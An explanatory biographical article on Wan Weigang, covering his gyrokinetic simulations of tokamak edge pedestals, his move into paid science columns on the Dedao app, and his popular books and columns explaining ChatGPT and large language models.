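# Wan Weigang: from plasma physicist to science columnist

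## Who is Wan Weigang, and what did he do as a physicist?

Wan Weigang (万维钢) is a Chinese science writer and former plasma physicist. He writes 精英日课 (Elite Daily Lessons), a subscription column on Dedao (得到), a Chinese app that sells audio and text courses, columns and e-books. Since 2023 he has also been a popular explainer of ChatGPT for Chinese readers. That work often refers to large language models and artificial general intelligence (AGI). A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. AGI is AI that does every kind of mental work at least as well as capable humans. Earlier, Wan worked on a narrow and difficult problem in fusion research: why the outer edge of a very hot plasma becomes unstable.

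He did that work at the University of Colorado, publishing as Weigang Wan. He was there by November 2010, when Parker, Wan and colleagues (2010) presented the poster *Gyrokinetic Simulations of Edge Pedestal Turbulence* at a meeting of the American Physical Society in Chicago. He was still there in March 2012, when his main paper on the subject, *Global Gyrokinetic Simulation of Tokamak Edge Pedestal Instabilities* (Wan, Parker and colleagues, 2012), listed his affiliation as the Department of Physics in Boulder. The evidence that this physicist became the columnist is the afterword to the columnist's book *拐点* (Turning Point, 2024), where he writes that he used to be a physicist and that ten years earlier he was researching unstable states in fusion plasma. He doesn't name the university there, but the name and the topic match, and the dates roughly do too.

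### Why the edge of the plasma matters

A fusion reactor would get its energy by joining light nuclei, which takes temperatures of around 100 million degrees. At that temperature, electrons separate from the nuclei and the gas becomes a plasma, which conducts electricity and responds to magnetic fields. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses a magnetic field to keep the plasma away from its walls. The field lines wind around the ring on surfaces nested like the layers of an onion. Particles move easily along the lines but leak only slowly from one surface to the next.

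With enough heating, the leak at the edge suddenly drops. Physicists call this state the high-confinement mode, or H-mode. A thin layer at the edge acts as a barrier, and the pressure rises steeply across it. This layer is called the edge pedestal because the pressure of the whole interior stands on top of it. A higher pedestal generally means a hotter, denser core and more fusion.

But a steep pressure gradient also drives instabilities. The pedestal builds up until it collapses in a burst called an edge localized mode, which throws heat and particles at the wall. Then the pedestal builds up again. Present machines can withstand this, but in a much larger one such as ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, big bursts could wear out the wall. Designers therefore want to predict how high and wide a pedestal can get.

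When Wan was working on the problem, the leading answer was a model called EPED, by Philip Snyder of General Atomics and colleagues. EPED combines two limits:

- The peeling-ballooning mode is a ripple of medium wavelength. The pressure gradient and the electric current at the edge drive it together, and it's the usual explanation for the bursts.
- The kinetic ballooning mode is a ripple of shorter wavelength that appears when the pressure gradient gets too steep. In the model it holds the gradient down between bursts.

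Each limit gives a relation between the pedestal's height and its width, and the model's prediction is the point where the two cross. EPED matched measured pedestals well. But the calculations behind it treated the plasma as a fluid, and Wan and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet verified the peeling-ballooning mode with a more realistic calculation that follows the particles. The kinetic ballooning mode inherently needs such a calculation, and simulations of the edge hadn't clearly shown the mode's threshold.

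### What a gyrokinetic simulation computes

A complete description of a plasma would state how many particles of each kind are at every position and velocity, which takes six dimensions plus time. Each ion circles its magnetic field line many millions of times a second, much faster than the instabilities of interest here. A gyrokinetic simulation therefore averages over the circling and treats each particle as a small charged ring that drifts through the field. This removes one of the six dimensions but keeps the effects that a fluid model loses, such as the finite size of the ion's orbit.

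GEM, the Colorado group's code, does this with sample particles. It adds up their charges and currents on a grid, computes the electric and magnetic fields from those, moves the particles accordingly, and repeats. It follows only the departure from a known background state, which reduces statistical noise.

To study stability, the researchers start with a tiny ripple and find its growth rate and frequency. The ripple's amplitude grows as exp(γt), where γ is the growth rate, and the frequency gives how fast and in which direction the ripple travels. The researchers repeat this for different values of n, the number of wave crests around the ring.

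### From the posters to the 2012 paper

The 2010 poster already contained much of the later picture. Parker and colleagues found two branches of instability in the pedestal, one at low n and one at high n. Magnetic effects strengthened the low-n branch and weakened the high-n one. When the team made the pedestal progressively thinner at a fixed height, the growth rate first fell and then rose, which they took as consistent with a kinetic ballooning mode. But their best guess for the dominant instability was an electron drift wave, which is driven by the steep density gradient and hardly depends on temperature gradients.

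In that poster's simulations, small ripples grew faster in H-mode than in ordinary low-confinement plasma. But when the group ran the simulations until the turbulence leveled off, the H-mode plasma lost less heat, so a fast-growing ripple doesn't necessarily mean a large heat loss.

A year later, in Salt Lake City, Parker, Wan and Chen (2011) presented *Flux tube gyrokinetic simulations of the edge pedestal*. A flux tube is a thin bundle of field lines, and simulating one takes much less computation than simulating the whole edge. They thanked Richard Groebner and Philip Snyder of General Atomics for experimental profiles. Both became co-authors of the 2012 paper, so Snyder, the main author of EPED, took part in testing its assumptions.

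For that paper the team simulated the whole edge region, from about 90% to 99.9% of the plasma's radius. They used 1,048,576 sample particles per species on a grid of 64 by 32 by 32 cells. The temperature and density profiles came from discharges (single plasma pulses) 136051 and 132016 on DIII-D, the tokamak that General Atomics runs in San Diego. Discharge 136051 was an obvious choice because experimenters had already seen signs of a kinetic ballooning mode in it.

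Using the experimental profiles unchanged, Wan and colleagues found two instabilities, with similar results across the discharges. Up to about n = 21, the fastest-growing ripple traveled in the direction electrons drift. The team identified it as a kinetic version of the peeling-ballooning mode. At higher n, a slower-growing ripple mostly traveled in the direction ions drift.

The simulation only partly matched the measurements. In discharge 136051, experimenters had recorded an "ion band" of density fluctuations at 50–150 kHz and an "electron band" at 200–400 kHz. The simulated high-n ripple had a frequency of 160 kHz, close to the ion band, but the peeling-ballooning mode was at around 800 kHz, about twice the electron band. The ion ripple was also dominant in the experiment but not in the simulation.

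The second problem was how the high-n ripple responded to β, the ratio of the plasma's pressure to the magnetic field's pressure. A kinetic ballooning mode grows slowly below a critical β. Once β passes that value, the growth rate rises sharply and the frequency jumps. The ripple had the right shape for a ballooning mode but showed no such jump.

### What changed the growth

The team's answer was magnetic shear. Physicists describe the pitch of the field lines on each nested surface by the safety factor q, the number of times a line goes the long way around the ring for each time it goes the short way. Shear, ŝ = d ln q / d ln ρ, is how quickly the pitch changes with the radius ρ. The team used flux-tube runs to find the most unstable spot in the steep part of the pedestal, then flattened q there to make the shear zero in that very small region.

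When the team lowered the shear all at once, the growth of the peeling-ballooning mode dropped sharply, while the high-n ripple grew slightly faster and became the dominant instability. When they lowered it gradually, the growth of the peeling-ballooning mode also fell gradually. The team then varied β, with electron-ion collisions included, and the missing signature appeared in both discharges. The experimental β was well above the critical value, so the mode was unstable and could limit how steep the pedestal gets. Earlier in the paper, however, the team places the pedestal "very near" the threshold, which is a little hard to reconcile with "well above".

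Two other ingredients mattered less:

- Collisions lowered the critical β of the kinetic ballooning mode and raised its growth rate.
- The radial electric field at the edge, which physicists generally expect to calm the pedestal, made the peeling-ballooning mode grow faster in these runs.

The researchers got the result they were looking for only after adjusting q by hand, which is an obvious objection to their work. Their defense was that nobody knew q well in that region. It's very hard to measure in the pedestal, so experimenters usually infer it from a model of the bootstrap current, which the plasma's own pressure gradient generates and which tends to flatten q. The magnetic reconstruction for discharge 136051 had left out the correction for this current, although the one for 132016 had included it. The team could also point to their earlier simulations of discharge 98889, where the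 shear was already close to zero across the steep region and the peeling-ballooning mode didn't appear.

This is a reasonable defense, but it makes the finding conditional. If the shear is low, the kinetic ballooning mode takes over. It was still unclear whether the shear was low in these two discharges, and the authors asked for better measurements of q and better models of the bootstrap current. The runs also covered only the early growth of small ripples, which, as the 2010 poster had shown, isn't enough to determine how much heat escapes.

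The finding about method seems more secure. The peeling-ballooning mode appeared when the team simulated the whole edge but not when they simulated a flux tube, so the flux-tube method used the year before, which takes less computation, would have missed the fastest-growing instability.

### Where the question stands

Researchers still use the kinetic ballooning threshold to predict pedestals. In *Stability and Transport of Gyrokinetic Critical Pedestals*, Parisi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) start from a measured plasma, create many variants with different pedestal widths and heights, and run gyrokinetic simulations at several radii in each. They treat a pedestal as unattainable if the kinetic ballooning mode is unstable at every radius in the pedestal's half-width. To help identify the mode, they repeat each simulation with a slightly higher β, relying on the same kind of dependence that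 Wan's team had used. For two discharges on NSTX, a more compact tokamak at Princeton, the resulting limit agreed very well with the measured pedestal. For one on DIII-D, the measurement was consistent with both the gyrokinetic limit and EPED's simpler fluid version of that limit, given a 20% uncertainty.

The most recent work on DIII-D gives less support to the 2012 picture. In *Microtearing Thresholds and Second-Stable Ballooning in the DIII-D Pedestal*, Hatch, Leppin and colleagues (2026) built 14 versions of each of three other discharges, scaling the temperature and density gradients to between 0.7 and 1.1 times the measured values. In all three, the instability that set in around the measured gradients was the microtearing mode, in which small-scale tearing of the magnetic field lets heat escape. Hatch and colleagues found that this mode also drives out particles, though many physicists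 had thought it limits only the electron temperature. They concluded that it can therefore limit the pressure across much of the pedestal without the kinetic ballooning mode.

The kinetic ballooning mode was mostly stable in the middle of the pedestal because of second stability, in which a steep enough pressure gradient at low magnetic shear changes the magnetic geometry and suppresses ballooning again. The mode was active mainly at the pedestal's foot, where the shear is higher. Wan's team saw nearly the reverse, with lower shear making the mode slightly worse. The discharges are different, though, and Hatch and colleagues allow that the boundary conditions in their global runs might have hidden some ballooning modes, so this doesn't directly refute Wan's result. Wan and colleagues had also noted in 2012 that their cases should lie near the second-stability region. Still, 42 self-consistent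 equilibria are stronger evidence than two discharges with a hand-flattened q. For DIII-D, the kinetic ballooning mode now looks like a weaker candidate for the main limit than it did in 2012, though the importance of magnetic shear has held up.

### Leaving physics

Wan finished *拐点* in March 2024, so his "ten years ago" puts the end of his fusion research at around 2014. He makes the remark while discussing a Princeton team that had just used AI to predict a plasma instability 300 milliseconds in advance and steer away from it. Wan writes that he had never imagined anyone could do this, and that in his day he and his colleagues only studied which configurations tend to become unstable, which was pure science and far from practical use. Elsewhere in the book, he says that if he were still a researcher, he would give ChatGPT the recent papers in his field and ask it to suggest topics.

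## How did a blog lead to books and a paid column?

Wan began writing for the public while he was still a physicist in Colorado. He kept a blog in Chinese under the pen name 同人于野, the opening words of the thirteenth hexagram in the *Book of Changes*, which mean roughly "fellowship with others in the open country". The blog's title, 学而时嘻之, changes one character in the first line of Confucius's *Analects*, turning "practicing" what one has learned into "laughing" at it. Many posts applied research findings to everyday questions, and his first books did the same.

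### The books and the end of his research

Wan's first book, 《万万没想到：用理工科思维理解世界》, came out in 2014. The title means roughly "Who Would Have Thought: Understanding the World with a Science and Engineering Mindset". Wan argues that everyday questions call for the habits of scientists and engineers, who consider trade-offs, use numbers and look for controlled evidence. An engineer assumes that every benefit involves a trade-off, so the useful question about a school or a diet is what you'd have to give up for it. Calling something "risky" or "healthy" means little without saying how risky or how healthy it is. A story about a person who did something and then succeeded isn't much evidence unless you know how similar people did without it.

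The title of a later book, 《智识分子》, is a pun on 知识分子, the usual Chinese word for an intellectual, which means a person of knowledge. Wan replaces the first character with a similar-sounding one that means wisdom, which suggests someone who judges well rather than someone who knows a lot of facts. Critics of the business he was about to join would draw much the same distinction.

It isn't clear when he gave up physics. He was still working in the field in about 2014, so he may have stayed for a while after his first book. In *拐点*, he comments on his old work but doesn't say why he left.

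### The market he joined

Science writers in China soon had a new way to earn a living. In 2012 Luo Zhenyu, a former television producer, had started *Logical Thinking*, a free online talk show about books that by his own count attracted more than 10 million followers. His next project was Dedao, an app that charges for almost everything. The name means "to get it", according to Xing (2017) in *The price of knowledge*, an article in the newspaper China Daily. In March 2017 Luo ended the weekly show and made his content exclusive to the app.

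Accounts differ on when Dedao, called iGet in English, launched. getAbstract, a Swiss company that sells book summaries, gives November 2015, while RADII's *"Paid Knowledge" App iGet Shows Another Side of the Chinese Internet* (2017) gives May 2016. Perhaps one date is for a trial version. Dedao grew quickly either way. By getAbstract's dating, it had 5.58 million users after 16 months and had sold more than 1.44 million subscriptions. By December 2017 it reported 12.86 million users.

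On several Chinese apps, the usual product was a year's subscription to one expert's recorded mini-lectures. Elephant Room's *Chinese Podcasts* (2017) reports that each lecture ran 10 to 20 minutes and that a year of them usually cost between 99 and 200 yuan. Dedao had 31 such programs by late 2017, and the most popular, an economics course by Xue Zhaofeng, had more than 215,000 subscribers.

Some of the other columns show what this could be worth to a writer:

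- Li Xiaolai, an angel investor, charged 199 yuan a year for a weekly newsletter on personal finance. China Daily reported that he had more than 150,000 subscribers by May 2017, after about ten months, and revenue of 30 million yuan.
- Luo Yonghao, who ran a smartphone company, had more than 30,000 subscribers at the same price for his articles on startups.
- Zhang Xiaoyu, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, wrote short histories of big companies and had more than 8,000 paying readers within a month.

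Even the smallest of these comes to about 1.6 million yuan a year before costs and any share the app keeps. So a writer could make a living from a column without being a celebrity, though it presumably helped to already have readers, as Wan did.

V. B. Vinogrodskaya, a Russian scholar who has studied Dedao and a rival app, links the format to three features of the Chinese internet: people mostly go online by phone, paid knowledge has become an industry, and scholars are used to appearing in the media. As a physicist with a popular blog, Wan suited the format well.

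The business kept growing, and in 2020 Dedao's parent company applied to list on a Shenzhen stock exchange, seeking to raise 1.04 billion yuan at a valuation of 4 billion. Chen reports in *Online education platform Siwei Zaowu files for ChiNext IPO* that the app then had over 3.5 million monthly active users.

### What subscribers get

Wan calls the column annual, but an instalment from July 30, 2020 belongs to the fourth season, and the fifth was still covering events in 2023. Two consecutive one-year seasons can't span that long, so either there was a break between them or one ran for more than a year.

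A typical instalment restates a recent book or paper, often one written in English, for readers who probably won't read the original. One chapter of *拐点*, which Wan built from the column, presents *The Age of AI* by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist at MIT. Wan opens the chapter with an antibiotic called halicin. Researchers at MIT trained a program on about 2,000 molecules, each marked as able or unable to stop bacteria, and then had it search 61,000 others for one that worked, wasn't toxic and didn't resemble known antibiotics. It found only one, by features that chemists hadn't known to look for.

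Wan introduces the book only at this point, along with its thesis that machine intelligence is an event on the scale of the Enlightenment, because people are no longer the only ones who discover how the world works. He contrasts Plato, who wanted knowledge in the form of explicit reasons, with Wittgenstein, who thought that some likenesses between things are too vague for any rule. Wan gives the example of a cat, which people can recognize but can't define precisely. He takes halicin as evidence for Wittgenstein's view and against Plato's.

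This is good teaching, and the cat example explains a lot in very few words. But it's hard to tell what comes from the book and what comes from Wan. Halicin and Wittgenstein are both in *The Age of AI*, and a subscriber who hadn't read it could easily take them for Wan's own additions.

Research papers require more translating. Another chapter covers a 2021 finding by researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A neural network first learned to answer its training problems while failing on new ones. After much more training, it began to get the new ones right too, which the researchers called "grokking". Wan turns this into a story about a student of impromptu speaking who learns to reproduce model speeches perfectly but is lost on any new topic. His teacher keeps drilling him, and one day he can speak on anything. Wan then reports that the network did very well on the training problems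 within 10,000 steps, showed the first signs of success on new ones at around 100,000, and got almost all of them right at a million.

The story matches the general pattern of the finding and is easy to remember, but it makes the finding sound broader than it was. The paper's subtitle, which Wan prints in a footnote, limits the result to "small algorithmic datasets", and the new problems were exercises of the same kind as the old ones, much narrower than an open-ended speech. By the end of the chapter, Wan presents grokking as one of two reasons why large language models can reason, which is a stronger claim than the paper supports.

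He ends that chapter with a passage on steady accumulation by the ancient philosopher Xunzi, in which piled-up earth becomes a mountain and brings wind and rain, and gathered water becomes a deep pool where dragons are born. Wan matches these images to successive levels of machine ability. Many Chinese readers know the passage from school, so it links the new material to something familiar.

His method is similar outside AI. Wan says he has explained the ideas of Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, many times in the column, and his preface to the Chinese edition of Wolfram's essays, printed in the journal 数学文化 in 2025, summarizes them in six points. The first is that the world is fundamentally a computation. Wan gives the example of steamed buns. If you buy six in the morning, eat two and put four in the refrigerator, there are still four at noon. Nothing vanishes for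 no reason, which suggests that everything runs automatically on fixed rules.

He also gives subscribers definite opinions that they can disagree with. He calls Wolfram the Kant of our time and thinks the theory is probably right. He adds that such an orderly world makes him doubt that we live in a computer simulation, since the operator could change the rules at any time or do favors for people he liked. That argument isn't very strong, because a simulation would look just as orderly if its operator left it alone.

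### The questions

Questions from subscribers, who sign with screen names, follow the lesson. One parent, whose child was in middle school and planned to work in AI, asked which subjects the child should concentrate on.

Wan works backward from the job. Employers in the field care a lot about university majors, so the child first needs to get into a good university that teaches computer science, statistics or a similar subject, perhaps with psychology or philosophy as a second subject. For now, that makes mathematics the priority, followed by wide reading. He is less certain about foreign languages and programming. Software already does much of both, but he'd keep them because learning them also trains the mind and the same software makes them easier to learn. Calligraphy and music lessons take a great deal of time, effort and money, and he expects them to become worse value compared with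 other activities, so he says the family should drop them unless the child really likes them.

Here Wan applies the first book's method to a family's week. The child has a limited number of hours, and parents have to decide whether each activity is worth its share. Of the three habits, though, he uses only the trade-off. He gives no numbers and cites no evidence that music lessons are losing value, so his advice to parents is an intelligent person's guess.

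He seems aware of this limit. Another subscriber asked about "wild" problems, in which your own life is at stake and you can't know in advance whether you'll like the result. Wan replied that whether to learn programming or take the postgraduate entrance exam is a wild problem for the person asking but a tame one for him, since he can give the best answer he knows without having to live with it.

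The questions also show that some people follow the column for years. One subscriber recalled Wan's remark in the fourth season about two dark clouds hanging over physics, and asked whether ChatGPT could resolve them if given the latest research. Wan answered that a model might guess a correct new theory, but that physicists find new physics with telescopes and particle colliders, not by sitting in an office and talking.

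### Is it learning?

The standard complaint about apps like Dedao is that they sell digests to people who want to feel well-read. A social media writer using the name Shi Yi made it in a widely shared 2017 article called "Luo Zhenyu's Scam". *Why Money Can't Buy You Knowledge*, an opinion piece in the English-language online magazine Sixth Tone, made a milder version of the argument. It found no evidence of a scam in the legal sense, but argued that many middle-class city dwellers suffer from "knowledge anxiety", the sense that everyone around them knows more, and that the apps relieve this without requiring them to think.

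The essay bases its main point on 知识, the ordinary Chinese word for knowledge. It takes the first character to mean the information in your head and the second to mean understanding and the ability to tell ideas apart. It argues that paid columns, at 199 yuan a year, supply information that customers mistake for understanding, because Chinese schools have taught them to memorize model answers. In its view, real learning means questioning what you think you know, which nobody else can do for you.

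Some of this is fair, since Dedao did sell digests. In April 2017 it made a deal with getAbstract to offer audio summaries of foreign books in Mandarin, Xing reported. But the essay relies mostly on the writer's own memories of school and has no data on what subscribers do with the lessons. It also credits Dedao and the question-and-answer site Zhihu with more than 50 million paying customers between them, which looks doubtful because Dedao had perhaps 10 million users at the time, paying or not.

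At an internet conference in December 2017, Luo defended Dedao by saying that it takes things that used to be extremely expensive and offers them to everyone at a very low price, with few barriers to entry, RADII reported. That's a reasonable case for the app, and a year of lessons from a working economist for the price of a few books does look cheap. But it doesn't address the complaint that people learn little from listening to digests. If that's true, making digests cheap mostly means that more people buy them.

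Sales figures can't settle this, and usage figures help only slightly more. In May 2017 Dedao announced 7.36 million users and 670,000 daily active ones, according to Elephant Room, so about one user in eleven opened the app on a given day. That's low for an app that sells daily lessons, but the total includes people who never bought anything, and paying subscribers may well have used it much more regularly. By the standards of Wan's first book, a proper test would compare subscribers with similar people who spent the same hours on something else, such as reading the original books.

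The Sixth Tone essay doesn't mention Wan, and its complaint only partly fits him. He does read books so that his subscribers don't have to, but he also argues with the material, takes questions and, at least in *拐点*, gives footnotes, so a reader who doubts the story about the speech student can look up the paper. He shares the critics' view of stored-up information, writing in the preface to *拐点* that public information is worth less and less and that people should save their own new ideas and interpretations.

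He isn't very protective of the paywall either. When a subscriber asked whether Dedao's paid courses were out of ChatGPT's reach, Wan said that search engines couldn't access them, then turned to the lawsuits over training AI on copyrighted work. Although he sells his own writing by subscription, he hoped the courts would allow all such training, because he thought humanity gains when AI knows as much as possible.

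## How did he come to write about AI, and what does he do now?

Wan came to AI through his column. On July 30, 2020, he devoted an instalment of its fourth season to GPT-3, a new large language model from OpenAI, and called it "shockingly good". In the preface to *拐点* he recalls that GPT-3 could already write a program or an article from a short description, though not very well. OpenAI hadn't opened it to ordinary users, so he couldn't try it himself, and he admits it didn't make a deep impression on him.

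He wasn't an early believer in language models either. In the fifth season, before ChatGPT came out, he wrote an instalment about programs that draw pictures, called "Our Column Is Now Using AI". He thought then that AI understood very little about the real world. He quoted Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, who argued that language carries only a small part of what people know, so a language model could never come close to human intelligence.

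Wan changed his mind after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. He explains why in a reply to a subscriber, who had pointed out that a baby learns the word "apple" while seeing, touching and eating one, and asked what kind of understanding a model could get from text alone. Wan mentioned the old instalment and said that his view had been badly shaken. He had listened to a podcast interview with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that a model trained only on text knew that purple is closer to blue than to red. Sutskever thought that learning about colors from text was slower than seeing them, but not necessarily flawed. Wan now thought that a language model's understanding of the world might already be good enough, and that LeCun was perhaps being narrow-minded.

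The color example is rather weak evidence for such a big change of mind. Plenty of texts state or imply which colors are similar, and Wan says that Sutskever never explicitly claimed the model had worked this out for itself; Wan inferred it from the context. But he had also been using the new models for months by then, which probably influenced him at least as much.

### Following the boom

Wan covered AI as a serial within the fifth season. He read new research, compared what leading thinkers said about AI and tried the products himself. The dates in his footnotes suggest he worked fast. Most footnotes in the first chapter of *拐点* list March 8, 2023, as the access date, a week before GPT-4 came out. A Microsoft paper he discusses there was only nine days old at the time.

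In that paper, researchers showed a model a still from the film *WALL-E* and asked which studio had created the characters. It answered Disney, which owns Pixar, instead of Pixar itself. They then had the model describe the picture in detail, gave the description back to it and asked again, and it answered Pixar. Wan uses the example to explain "chain of thought", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

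His own tests were simpler. He asked ChatGPT whether a baseball bat could be hidden in a person's ear, and it said no, because an ear is much too small. Then he asked why the Monkey King, the hero of the novel *Journey to the West*, could keep his iron staff in his ear. ChatGPT answered that the story is fiction and the staff can change size. Wan thought it very unlikely that anyone had written an article about bats in ears, so he concluded that the model must be doing some reasoning. He also reported that GPT-4 got a random sum wrong. When he typed in 1231 × 434523 + 323 × 34636, it confidently gave 546,106,021 instead of 546,085,241.

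These printed tests were probably more useful to his readers than they would have been to Americans, because OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China.

Sometime before March 2024, Wan moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he interviewed AI developers and the founders of companies that used AI. The only one of these conversations with a named person that he describes in any detail is a lunch in early 2024 with Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist who had left OpenAI. Wan had written a preface to the Chinese edition of Stanley's book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, which argues for following what is new and interesting instead of fixed goals. Stanley worried that OpenAI was concentrating so heavily on large models that it might miss other routes to AGI. When Wan asked which routes, Stanley said the worry was only theoretical.

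Most of the other people he quotes are anonymous:

- An engineer at a large Silicon Valley company shared Stanley's worry. Every company had invested so much in the same approach, the engineer said, that a better one might go unnoticed.
- The founders of two companies that process documents for financial institutions had replaced their older language software with GPT. A company that makes tools for testing software had done the same with its own algorithms.
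- An engineer at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, blamed bureaucracy and the purchase of DeepMind, another AI company, for letting OpenAI get ahead.

Readers can't check these accounts, and Wan doesn't always give them much weight. After giving the Google engineer's explanation, he favors one of his own, based on Clayton Christensen's business book *The Innovator's Dilemma*. Google earned its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot's answers leave little room for them, so Google had a reason not to build one. The interviews did give him some useful news, though. In March 2024, when a new video generator called Sora was getting most of the attention, he told readers that Silicon Valley companies were concentrating on agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf.

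### From serial to book

Wan finished the manuscript of *拐点* on March 9, 2024, and Taihai Publishing House (台海出版社) in Beijing published the first edition in May. The subtitle, 站在AI颠覆世界的前夜, means "On the Eve of AI Overturning the World". The book has 383 numbered pages and cost 69 yuan, and its ISBN is 978-7-5168-3821-1.

Dedao's book team edited it. In his acknowledgments, Wan compares the work to making a language model. He likens his conversations with people such as Stanley and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark to pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. He compares the questions from the column's editor, Xiaoying, to fine-tuning, which is further training on selected material. The book team then adapted the result to the demands of publishing, which he compares to alignment, in which a model learns to behave as its makers intend.

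The book has six chapters, divided into 28 short sections:

1. "What Exactly Is ChatGPT?" covers how language models work and where they fail.
2. "When AI Enters Human Society" deals with productivity, the economy, business strategy and social effects.
3. The third chapter is about people, with sections on decisions, education, the professions, leadership and what remains distinctive about human intelligence.
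4. "Reasoning from the Known to the Unknown" is the most philosophical chapter. One of its sections is on the ELIZA effect, the habit of treating a program as if it were a person.
5. The practical chapter has sections on prompts (which Wan calls "incantations"), learning through conversation with ChatGPT, programming with GPT-4, setting up an AI assistant and using AI without noticing it.
6. "A Bigger Big Picture" goes from how companies train models to a profile of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

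The practical chapter takes up about 90 pages, nearly a quarter of the book, so Wan clearly meant readers to use these tools as well as have opinions about them. The last chapter has two sections on AI and, between them, a mostly self-help section on controlling and rewriting "your own neural network". Wan borrows that section's advice from the writer Shane Parrish, including not buying snacks if you want to eat fewer of them and never making a decision on the phone.

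He also kept a selection of subscribers' questions, some about worries that an American book might not have covered. Two subscribers asked whether a society coordinated by AI would amount to a planned economy. According to Wan, some Chinese internet bosses had claimed a few years earlier that AI would make planning workable. He answered that such a society would not be a planned economy, because planning is essentially command, not prediction. A factory owner who predicts that blue cloth will sell well next year and makes more of it is betting and can lose money. Under a plan, the state tells the factory how much blue cloth to make and fixes the price in advance.

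The book reads like a serial in places. The chapter on business strategy begins a few months after ChatGPT's release, while other passages mention Kissinger's death in late 2023 and the release of Sora in February 2024. Wan had evidently updated the old instalments without completely rewriting them. He knew that books on AI go out of date quickly, but hoped this one would last because it dealt with principles. He invited readers to subscribe to the column for later developments.

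### What he reads and passes on

Most of what Wan draws on first appeared in English. One source is *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, an essay by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing reasoning and the risks of AI. Steinhardt argues that as AI systems grow, they will behave in new ways that nobody could predict by extending current trends. Wan sums this up in six characters, 大就是不一样 ("big is just different"), and cites the essay in a footnote. Steinhardt wrote it as part of a series on how to think about the risks of future AI, but in this passage Wan uses it only to explain why large models are so capable.

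Wan gives the research papers more space. Besides the Microsoft paper and the one on grokking, he presents *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google. The paper collects tasks on which small models do no better than chance and models above a certain size suddenly do well. Wan oversimplifies when he says that these abilities appear only in models with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. In the paper, the size depends on the task, and GPT-3 began to add and subtract at 13 billion.

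Wan opens the first chapter with the book on AI by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, and he relies even more on another book in the second. *Power and Prediction*, by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, compares AI with electricity. Factories at first just replaced steam with electric power. Later they gave each machine its own motor, and finally they rearranged the whole building, which made the assembly line possible. Only the last step changed production as a whole, and the economists expect AI to follow a similar course. Wan builds two sections around this comparison, and a good part of what his book about ChatGPT says about the economy comes from theirs. But he tells his readers that the three economists were writing about AI that predicts things, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and not about systems like ChatGPT.

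He also uses some Chinese sources, which vary in quality. One is a detailed analysis of where GPT-3.5's abilities came from. Another is an article from 新智元, a technology news account on the messaging app WeChat, with a headline about Claude 3 "overturning" physics and chemistry. Wan takes two stories from that article about Claude 3, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In one, it solved a problem in two hours that a chemist had worked on for a year. In the other, it reproduced the central result of a quantum physicist's unpublished paper. Wan concludes that Claude can clearly produce knowledge that no human has published. Two anecdotes from a news account are much weaker evidence than the papers he cites elsewhere, and he doesn't warn readers of the difference.

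All this makes him an interpreter of AI research rather than an AI researcher. He describes himself as a science writer and, more modestly, as a writer who spends all day fighting battles on paper. His physics training evidently helps him with technical papers, but he sometimes makes mistakes that a specialist probably wouldn't. For example, he explains the "generative" in GPT by describing two networks that train against each other, one producing content and the other judging it. This describes a different technique, the generative adversarial network. GPT learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text, as Wan correctly explains later in the same chapter.

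### 2025 and 2026

Wan continued to introduce foreign thinkers after *拐点*. He wrote a preface for Wolfram's essays, *Adventures of a Computational Explorer* (万物皆计算 in Chinese). 数学文化 printed the preface in 2025, though he may have written it somewhat earlier. His interest in Wolfram goes back much further. The column's first season had already covered Rule 30, a very simple rule for coloring rows of squares. It produces a pattern with no visible regularity, so the only way to find out what comes next is to work through every step. In 2023 Wan used Wolfram's short book on ChatGPT for much of his account of what language models can't do. In the preface he lists Wolfram's achievements by age, from a paper on quantum field theory at 15 to a project to derive all the laws of physics at 61, ending with the ChatGPT book.

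His work since then is less clear, including whether he was still writing the column in December 2026 and which season it had reached.

One of his books has also come out in Taiwan, as 《人比AI凶》 ("People Are Fiercer Than AI"). It is probably an edition of *拐点*, whose preface has almost the same title, adapted from a line in a car-racing film about drivers having to be fiercer than their cars. The Taiwanese subtitle means "However strong AI gets, your micro-decisions are the key!" 臺北廣播電臺, the Taipei city government's radio station, broadcast two episodes on the book, probably in late 2025 or in 2026. The station's program list has no dates, but it seems to run from newest to oldest, and Wan's episodes are above two on Jung Chang's memoir *Fly, Wild Swans*, which came out in English in September 2025. Neither episode on Wan's book had a guest, so he didn't discuss it himself.
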